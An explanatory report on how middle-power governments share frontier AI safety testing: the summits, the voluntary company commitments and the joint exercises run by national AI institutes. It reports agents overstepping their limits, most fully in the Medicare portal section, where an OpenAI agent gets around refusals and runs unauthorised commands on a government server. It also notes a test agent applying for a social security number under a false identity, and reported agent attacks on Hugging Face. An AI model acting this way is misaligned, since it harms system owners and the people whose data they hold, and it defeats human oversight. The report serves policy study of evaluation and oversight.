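# Shared safety testing of frontier AI among middle powers: summits, treaties and smaller agreements

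## What is shared safety testing, and why do countries without frontier developers want it?

Shared safety testing is an arrangement in which several countries pool the work of examining frontier AI models for dangerous abilities and failures, so that no government has to do all of it alone or rely on the developer's own account. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of them, but people nearly everywhere use them and bear the consequences when they fail. Most governments therefore have to deal with products whose riskiest properties a foreign company settled months earlier, during training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) says that each of these governments must govern models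 "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax."

### What the tests examine, and who runs them

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Capability tests measure abilities that would help someone cause serious harm, such as knowledge useful for making chemical or biological weapons, or skill at breaking into computer systems. For example, a tester might give the model a deliberately vulnerable network and record how far it gets.

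Tests of behaviour check whether a model stays within its task and accepts correction or shutdown when nobody has asked it to do harm. They have become more pressing with the spread of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. Evaluation can itself trigger the behaviour it is meant to detect. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests, nineteen times in ten evaluation runs.

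Safeguard tests check whether the refusals, filters and monitoring around a model still work when a determined user tries to get past them. A model may pass these tests and still have dangerous capabilities that its safeguards hide, so testers often ask for a version with the safeguards switched off.

Developers test their own models and largely choose what to publish. Many governments have set up AI institutes, which are public bodies that evaluate advanced models and may have "safety", "security" or "standards" in their names. An independent evaluator is any qualified public or private body that tests a model and is not controlled by its developer. AI institutes and independent evaluators both need access to the model, and in most countries they get it only if the developer agrees.

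Pre-deployment testing is evaluation that finishes before a model is released to users. Testers can also start while the developer is still training the model and using it internally, or continue after release. Some rules tie the results to a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which extra duties or safeguards apply.

### Four degrees of sharing

The least demanding form of sharing is to exchange methods. Institutes tell one another how they design tasks, score answers and avoid common errors. Each still runs its own tests and draws its own conclusions, so no government gives up any authority. Singapore's AI Safety Institute does work of this sort, helping to develop evaluation tools and common best practices.

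In joint testing, institutes from several countries test the same model under an agreed protocol and compare their results. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, have done this. The partners must agree on which model to test, who may see the results, and what counts as a pass or a failure.

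Mutual recognition goes further, with one country accepting another's test results or approvals. A developer whose model had passed in South Korea would not have to repeat the tests in Canada. The Canadian government would save the cost of testing but would bear the consequences of any mistake the Korean testers made.

Finally, countries can require the same tests by law. They usually do this through a market-access condition, which a developer must meet before it may sell or offer a model in the country. A developer can decline an invitation to a joint test without penalty, but it can avoid a market-access condition only by leaving the market. Such laws are rare. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no binding evaluation duty on model developers in any of the twenty jurisdictions they surveyed, as of 30 July 2026.

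Countries do not have to take these steps in order. A parliament can require tests that no other country recognises, and two institutes can test together for years without a legal mandate.

### Treaties, smaller agreements and middle powers

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. A non-binding agreement is a declaration, memorandum or commitment whose breach has no legal consequence. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports one example, a September 2026 joint statement in which more than twenty leaders called for mandatory pre-deployment testing. A plurilateral agreement is one among a limited group of states, whether or not it binds them, so a treaty among six countries and a memorandum among the same six are both plurilateral.

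A memorandum is enough for countries to exchange methods and test models jointly. To set common legal requirements, they need national legislation whatever form their agreement takes, because a treaty on testing would bind the countries that joined it rather than developers. A developer in California would normally be affected only once one of those countries had written the tests into its own law.

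International-relations scholars have never agreed on a definition of "middle power". They rank states by material and military strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, or how their diplomats describe them. Canada and Australia are the textbook examples. Writers on AI tend to use the term more narrowly. The analyst Anton Leicht, for example, applies it to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China, which usually means countries such as the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Singapore, as well as the EU as a bloc.

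Schwab and colleagues object that defining middle powers by wealth leaves out governments whose rules matter for other reasons. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the paper's sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Schwab and colleagues instead define the group by its position in the AI economy, which is more useful for discussing testing. They count a country, or the EU, as a middle power if it hosts no frontier developer but has a market, institutions or regional influence that matter to frontier developers. The boundary is still imprecise, because France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train general-purpose models. Outside estimates of computing power put both companies below the frontier threshold at the end of July 2026, but a single large training run could move either country out of the group.

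### The Medicare portal

A 2026 case from Australia shows what that position means in practice. Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance system, Medicare, kept a website where researchers could look up aggregate statistics. An internal agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on official emails and text messages, reports that the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and then turned to the Medicare portal. There, on 18 June in the United States (early morning on 19 June in eastern Australia), it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal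 program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was more troubled that, when the portal refused the agent's requests, the agent found a way around the refusals.

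OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI began to search its records for similar behaviour. By 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare breach. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach and at least four weeks after learning of it. It sent the notification by email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

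Australia was also slow to respond. Services Australia's staff picked up the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and took the portal offline on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until 19 September. Albanese made it public on 24 September, Australian time. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, where Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to establish more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

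On its own authority, Australia closed the portal, opened a forensic investigation, complained to Altman directly and questioned the company in public, but it had no power to make OpenAI report the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that it was up to them whether to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

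Criminal law offered little help. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, pointed out that an AI agent is not a legal person and so cannot have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove the company's own intent or knowledge, for an act it may not have directed or foreseen. Whether OpenAI broke any law remains publicly unsettled, and Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked him in November.

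On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to create an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents rapidly. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The legislation is due in Parliament in 2027, so the regulator did not yet have these powers in November 2026. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is that the government should "consider" it.

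The case supports shared testing only in part. Most obviously, Australia lacked a right to be told, which a reporting law would have supplied without any test. A good test of behaviour might have helped. Testers could give an agent a research task, block one of its sources, and watch whether it looks for a way in. But the agent was an unreleased model running without the usual public safeguards, and OpenAI has said that the breaches happened while it was evaluating the model. Testing that began only as release approached could well have come too late. To cover cases like this, a common standard would have to apply to models during development, when foreign governments have the least access.

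### Why share, and why doubt it

The most practical reason to share testing is that few people can design and run these tests well, and public institutes compete for them with the companies whose models they examine. After the November announcement, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government's plan provided for such people and how anyone would know they were competent. A group of countries can divide the work, with one institute specialising in cyber tests and another in biological risks.

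Separate testing also duplicates work. A developer can sell the same trained model in every market and change only the documentation, so if ten institutes each check it for weapons knowledge, they repeat the same measurement. Some repetition is useful, because a second team may catch the first team's error, and a test in Indonesian or Portuguese can find failures that an English one misses. Sharing tests saves the most effort for capabilities that do not vary with language or place.

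The third reason is bargaining power, which probably matters most to ministers. Australia has things that AI companies want. When the breach became public, OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships with proposed data centres awaiting government clearance, as TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported. But the government also had to consider the US government, which had already denounced its plans for online safety rules as "censorship". Johanna Weaver, formerly Australia's chief cyber negotiator at the UN, argued that the country's record of regulating technology companies despite American resistance put it in a position to lead others. A group of countries asking for the same tests is harder to ignore than one country, and its members are harder to single out for retaliation. The Australian government had begun to think this way about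 incidents. The *Terms of Reference* for the rapid review, issued by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), mention Australia's part in "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting".

Cost is an obstacle. OpenAI said that its search for past misbehaviour by its agents was costing more than US$500,000 a day and used around 7,000 dedicated processors to go through some 50 petabytes of data. That was a review of old records, not a safety test, so the figure is only a rough guide to what a public institute would need to check a developer's account independently. Pooling budgets would help countries cover some of that cost, but not all of it.

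Secrecy among both developers and governments makes it difficult to share test results. Developers guard their models and records as commercial property, and test results can also serve as instructions for misuse. The Australian government has not published the full report of its rapid review, apparently for reasons of national security. While officials were still investigating, the head of information security at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to agree not to make the breach public without mutual consent. Countries that share results would have to trust each other with findings they hesitate to show their own citizens.

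The most serious doubt about shared testing is that it depends on developers' consent. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its own findings, and a body that needs a developer's goodwill for access has reason to avoid conflict with it. Leicht concludes more broadly from this weakness that middle powers' attempts to constrain frontier development through domestic regulation were always marginal and are now counterproductive, and that these countries would do better to govern how people and firms use the models. His argument is strongest against a country acting alone, and it is less clear that it holds for a group with a large combined market. Australia's cybersecurity agencies have urged the government to let OpenAI and Anthropic train models in the country to gain "access and influence" over leading systems. Australia would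 then be offering the companies something in return for cooperation that its law does not yet require.

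## What have the AI summits since Bletchley produced?

Governments first sought developers' cooperation on testing at a series of international AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The texts agreed at these summits are not binding, but most of the institutions and documents that shared testing could build on came out of the summits or developed alongside them.

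### Bletchley, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

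They were vaguer about testing. They said developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through testing, evaluation and other measures. Governments would work on metrics, testing tools and public-sector expertise, each in its own way. Nobody committed to testing a particular model or sharing the results.

A smaller group went further on 2 November, when ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the EU met the main Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI. China did not take part. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the outcome as a chair's statement, which is the host's summary of the meeting and was not signed by anyone.

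The governments present recognised that they had an "increasing role" in ensuring that models developed in their own countries were evaluated by outsiders before and after release. They planned to share the results with countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely, and to work towards shared methods and, "in due course", shared standards. This gave the main role to the governments of countries where developers are based, above all the United States. A country that only used the models was still responsible for protecting its own citizens, but it gained no right to examine a model and would see results only if whoever held them chose to share them.

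Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reports that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said the companies should no longer "mark their own homework", and notes that the agreement was non-binding. Six months later, three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-deployment testing had yet to give the UK's institute that access, according to a Politico report from late April 2024 cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The chair's statement has no deadline and no promise by any company to hand over a model, so the developers could delay without breaching it.

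### Seoul, May 2024

Governments adopted three texts at Seoul, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the Bletchley testing agreement adopted the Seoul Declaration and an annex stating their ambition to build an international network for AI safety science. This became the Network whose joint tests the next section examines. The following day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer Ministerial Statement. Mexico and New Zealand were new, while China, Brazil and Ireland, which had all joined at Bletchley, are missing from the list, and the texts give no reason.

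The ministers partly described what a common test would measure. They named two AI abilities that could pose severe risks: giving meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission. They recognised their role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their jurisdictions. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the declaration adopted there nine months later contained no thresholds.

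Alongside these texts, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by sixteen companies. The signatories included the leading American developers, China's Zhipu AI, France's Mistral AI, Canada's Cohere, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

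Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. This document explains how the company identifies and limits severe risks. The copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has eight clauses.

| Clause | What the companies undertook to do | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Which outside evaluations to take into account |
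| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain them, and monitor how close each model comes | Where the thresholds lie, and how much say governments have |
| III | Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) | How strong the safeguards must be |
| IV | Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it | Who decides whether the safeguards have worked |
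| V | Keep investing in the ability to do all this, and take account of emerging standards | How much to invest |
| VI | Keep to clauses I to V, with internal roles, responsibilities and resources | Whether anyone outside checks |
| VII | Publish how they are carrying out the commitments, and give trusted bodies such as home governments more detail | What to withhold as risky or commercially sensitive |
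| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, the framework and adherence to it | Whether outsiders take part at all |

Clause IV is the most demanding, because a company that followed it would sometimes have to abandon a model. But each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its safeguards are sufficient.

The commitments also define a company's "home government" as that of the country where it has its headquarters. Home governments may contribute to thresholds, evaluate models and receive confidential details. Other governments have none of these roles, although a home government can nominate other bodies as evaluators. A Californian developer could therefore honour all eight clauses while showing Australia's AI Safety Institute only what it publishes.

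### Have the companies kept their commitments?

When the deadline for publishing frameworks passed in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen original signatories had not fully kept their promise. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025. Its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight defaulters, which is consistent with METR's figures if IBM and Samsung are among them.

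The most recent check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers fewer companies. It uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 and examines nine developers, seven of which signed at Seoul. Five of those seven had published frameworks, but Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had not.

A published framework can commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its own decisions, with each of these four areas weighted equally. Researchers scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider", and two colleagues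 reviewed the scores for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had on each criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall has causes other than immature science. Canada's Cohere (8%) and South Korea's Naver (10%) scored lowest, which is awkward for middle powers that want to hold American developers to a common standard.

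Several of the weakest areas correspond to particular Seoul clauses. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, the subject of clause II, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most avoided committing to actions as serious as pausing development, which clause IV may require, by using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". The Seoul clauses also use "as appropriate" four times. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which is one way to implement clause VI.

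The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational benchmark that goes well beyond the Seoul text. A low score therefore does not prove that a company broke its promise. The study assessed documents rather than conduct, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

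Outsiders find it much harder to learn whether a company follows its own framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives this as the reason for bringing in independent reviewers. Most of the evidence on compliance comes from individual lapses. For example, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although xAI's framework committed it to sharing them.

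In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The company told TIME that it was fulfilling the commitments and that the UK's institute was among its outside testers. The Seoul text does not settle the dispute, because it commits companies to "publicly report model or system capabilities" but sets no deadline, and no one has the authority to rule on a complaint.

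The retreat from clause IV is more serious. The Future of Life Institute found, in results also covered by Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approached a red line. Some now made a pause conditional on what competitors did, although clause IV has no such exception. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly explained why, so a company could argue that it has revised its commitment rather than broken it. That defence fails if the company hasn't explained the change, and Stelling and colleagues had already found that companies had weakened some frameworks without clear justification.

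The commitments did not secure prompt reporting of incidents either. Companies had promised only to "work toward information sharing". OpenAI said in its response to the institute's survey that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of a serious incident. Evidence collection for the survey ended about two weeks before OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

Partial compliance of this kind is common. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the promises they made to the US government from 2023 onward. The average was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The rubric differs from SaferAI's, so the two averages aren't comparable, but in both cases public promises changed companies' behaviour only unevenly.

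### Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts 61 signatories to the Paris declaration, among them China, India, Germany and the African Union, and describes its priorities as safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI. The signatories noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits and added nothing specific on testing. (The Paris Call of November 2026 is a separate document.)

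The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in his Paris speech that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

Both countries returned for the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the series held in the Global South. This time, all the major AI powers adopted the declaration. According to Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 88 countries adopted it, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, along with the EU. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91, which includes international organisations.

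They had little reason to. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the declaration as a set of voluntary principles under seven pillars. Most of the pillars concern access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment and skills. The one closest to testing covers secure and trusted systems. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported the declaration together with a "$200 billion boost" in investment.

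Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027. The Swiss government joined both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, so it has already endorsed external evaluation and the search for common thresholds. As host, it could put that unfinished work back on the agenda and ask the twenty companies to account for what they promised.

### Why the agenda moved

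This is partly because hosts choose the programme. After Bletchley, CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* noted that the United Kingdom had been able to shape its summit around national goals, and predicted that South Korea and France would do the same. France was already putting public money into its own AI companies and backing open-source models. India wanted AI to serve economic growth and social inclusion. The safety agenda also lost its strongest government supporter besides Britain when the US administration changed in January 2025. That year the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names.

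Critics can fairly call this a loss of focus. The Seoul ministers let their work on the thresholds lapse just as the risks were becoming easier to demonstrate. Cybersecurity was one of the two fields that most worried governments at Bletchley. According to the Future of Life Institute, by the first half of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos system had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance.

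A more sympathetic view is that the shift was needed to bring in more countries. A government whose citizens have little access to AI has little reason to send its leader to a meeting about the dangers of the most advanced models. It may attend if the meeting also covers computing power, skills and public services. On this view, New Delhi was a success because the United States, China and the United Kingdom all backed the same text for the first time since Bletchley, and a much larger group of countries became used to discussing AI together.

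The Seoul Ministerial Statement counts against this second reading. Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all accepted its passages on external evaluation and severe risks, alongside full sections on innovation and inclusivity. The comparison is imperfect, since 27 countries are far fewer than 88 and China was not among the 27. Still, wider membership explains why development joined the agenda much better than it explains why testing left. The priorities of the later hosts and of the new US government probably mattered more to testing's removal.

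### What would have appeared anyway?

The summit declarations have had little effect, so the case for the summits rests mostly on what they helped to create. CSIS counts the British and American AI institutes, both announced around the time of the Bletchley summit, among that summit's major tangible outcomes. But both countries would probably have had public evaluators before long without it, since Britain built its institute out of an existing government taskforce and the United States already had a standards agency working on AI risk.

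The summits probably made more difference elsewhere. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada all set up institutes in 2024, the year the Seoul leaders pledged to create or expand such bodies and link them. Some of those governments might have acted anyway, but without the summits there would have been no obvious occasion to found the Network, which is the summit product most directly useful for shared testing.

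The summits also led to the International AI Safety Report. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support an independent report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it, according to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023). An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit and the first full edition for Paris. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in the same month as the New Delhi summit.

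Academics would have surveyed the evidence without any summit, but few governments would have felt obliged to take notice. At Seoul, leaders said they intended to use the report to "guide and align" their policies. The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025, so an assessment with government backing might have come eventually, though probably at least two years later. The report gives countries a common account of the evidence, which is a useful starting point for choosing tests, but they still have to agree on which tests to use.

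Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would almost certainly have published safety frameworks without the summits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that all three had released detailed policies before they signed at Seoul. Companies had begun publishing such policies in September 2023, before Bletchley. The other nine companies published theirs later, several within days of the February 2025 deadline, which is good evidence that the deadline prompted them.

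Legislation would eventually have forced some of these companies to write a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues point to the EU and California, whose rules for large developers now build on these frameworks. Lawmakers may have found the format easier to adopt because the companies had already accepted it at Seoul. The summit probably had the most effect on companies such as Cohere, Naver and G42, which faced less pressure from those laws and whose models were less likely to reach the thresholds first.

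## What has joint testing by national AI institutes shown?

The network of AI institutes that leaders proposed at Seoul ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The models tested are now old, and governments can learn almost nothing from their scores about the systems on sale in late 2026. The findings about testing methods are still more useful. Capable teams put the same questions to the same model and got results several percentage points apart, and they could explain the gap only after going through each other's code and records.

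### A network without legal powers

Nine countries and the European Commission launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership was the same in July 2026. Germany and Italy, whose leaders had backed the plan at Seoul, take part only through the EU.

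The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) sets out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Members "may" conduct joint exercises and would share results from their national testing "as appropriate". No member has to test a model, disclose a result or act on one, and the Network has no authority over developers.

By the time the members met in San Diego in December 2025, they had removed "safety" from the Network's name. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents the change as part of a new focus on the science behind evaluation. The UK took over as coordinator for 2026. The American institute has changed its name twice, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through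 CAISSI partnership*.

Members bring unequal resources to joint testing. The UK institute created Inspect, the testing software used in much of the joint work, and led the cyber tests in the second and third exercises. By April 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, and had tested Anthropic's Mythos (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Australia relied on researchers from five outside organisations for the February 2025 exercise, including the national science agency's Data61 unit and a university institute (Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025)). It contributed to the Network's 2026 guidance through its own AI Safety Institute.

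### The three exercises

American, British and Singaporean staff ran the first exercise as a proof of concept in October and November 2024. They met weekly to compare notes and published the results in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which tested safeguards in ten languages and included a set of cyber tasks. The network's members presented it at the Paris summit in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reported the language tests in full in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

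The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists about seventy contributors. The United States is not among the named participants, although the cyber team used an American implementation of one of the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks).

| Exercise | Models | Material | Number of trials | Grading |
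|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks: school mathematics, reading comprehension, and a multilingual test in 14 languages | No figure published | Automatic scoring against known answers |
| February 2025, safeguards | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks | One run per language | A third model, then people, whose verdict prevailed |
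| February 2025, cyber | Mistral Large | 40 Cybench tasks in English and Korean, and 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark | Ten attempts at each, or 800 and 130,000 in total | Members analysed the transcripts |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models acting as agents, one closed and one open | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools | One run per model and language | Two other models, and people, whose verdict prevailed |
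| July 2025, cyber | Two unnamed open models | 40 Cybench and 79 InterCode tasks | Ten attempts per task in the baseline | Whether the agent found a hidden string of text |

In the February language test, human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 points of those in English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's rules), especially in languages other than English. On privacy, results were worse in English than in the other languages.

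The July agents did much worse. The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the fraud and leakage tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. The failures included both unsafe behaviour and incompetence. An agent passed a malicious task by refusing it, but failed a harmless one if it refused or could not use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of harmless tasks because of execution errors. The French institute concluded that a single pass rate across such different tasks was extremely difficult to interpret.

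In the cyber strand, success depended more on the choice of benchmark than on anything else the testers varied. In runs comparing different prompts, the two models, when given the basic prompt, succeeded in 67.5% and 56.5% of attempts on InterCode but only 10.5% and 8.2% on the harder Cybench. A government would therefore learn very little from a pass rate without knowing which benchmark was used.

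Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 all date from 2024, so none of these percentages should guide a decision about a current model. The reasons the percentages varied are still relevant, because an institute testing a newer model has to make the same choices.

### Prompts and run settings

The November 2024 exercise offers the clearest comparison because institutes in Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States ran the same tests separately. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore recorded 89.9% and the United States 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and transcripts, and traced the difference to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the code that extracted its final answer. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%. The British score of 94.8% was still 1.6 points below the American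 one, more than their published margins of error combined.

The teams' scores differed on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, and fixing a bug could not resolve the difference. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and scored 82.7 out of 100. Singapore and the UK both used basic instructions. Singapore added four examples and scored 77.5, while the UK added none and scored 73.3.

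All three scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. The American score is closer to what the model can do when a skilled user prompts it, and the British score is closer to what it does with little help. When testing for a dangerous ability, a government will usually want the American figure, because an attacker may also prompt the model carefully. A regulator that compared one developer's British score with another's American score could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

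Some settings mattered less than the testers had expected. In the July cyber strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia agreed on a common baseline, then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes.

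Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, mattered for one of the two models. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E in their analysis but as Model F in their closing recommendations. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the reference to Model F, so an evaluator who had only that summary would adjust the wrong model.

### The software around the model

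Faults in an agent's tools or computer environment can look like a lack of ability. Testers in the July cyber strand searched the InterCode transcripts for signs of such faults and found them in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent could not download a file that testers could open in an ordinary browser.

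A more capable model might have worked around these obstacles, so Seah and colleagues warn that the success rates may be too low. Underestimating a model's abilities is more dangerous in a safety test than overestimating them, because an institute could report that a model was bad at hacking when the institute's own test environment had stopped it from trying.

The fraud and leakage tests had a related problem. To avoid doing harm, their tools only imitated real services, and some imitations were poor. A mock search tool for GitHub, the code-sharing site, did not accept the site's usual search terms, which agents kept using. Some agents also appeared to notice that the situation was artificial. One generated a false identity and applied for a US social security number, while advising that such simulations be used responsibly. It is hard to know whether it would have done the same if it had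 thought the request was real.

For the February 2025 cyber tests, members agreed on their prompts in advance and used Inspect throughout. Sharing software removed some differences between their tests. Members found that these changes sped up the review and reduced the work of reconciling results, compared with the November exercise.

### Translation

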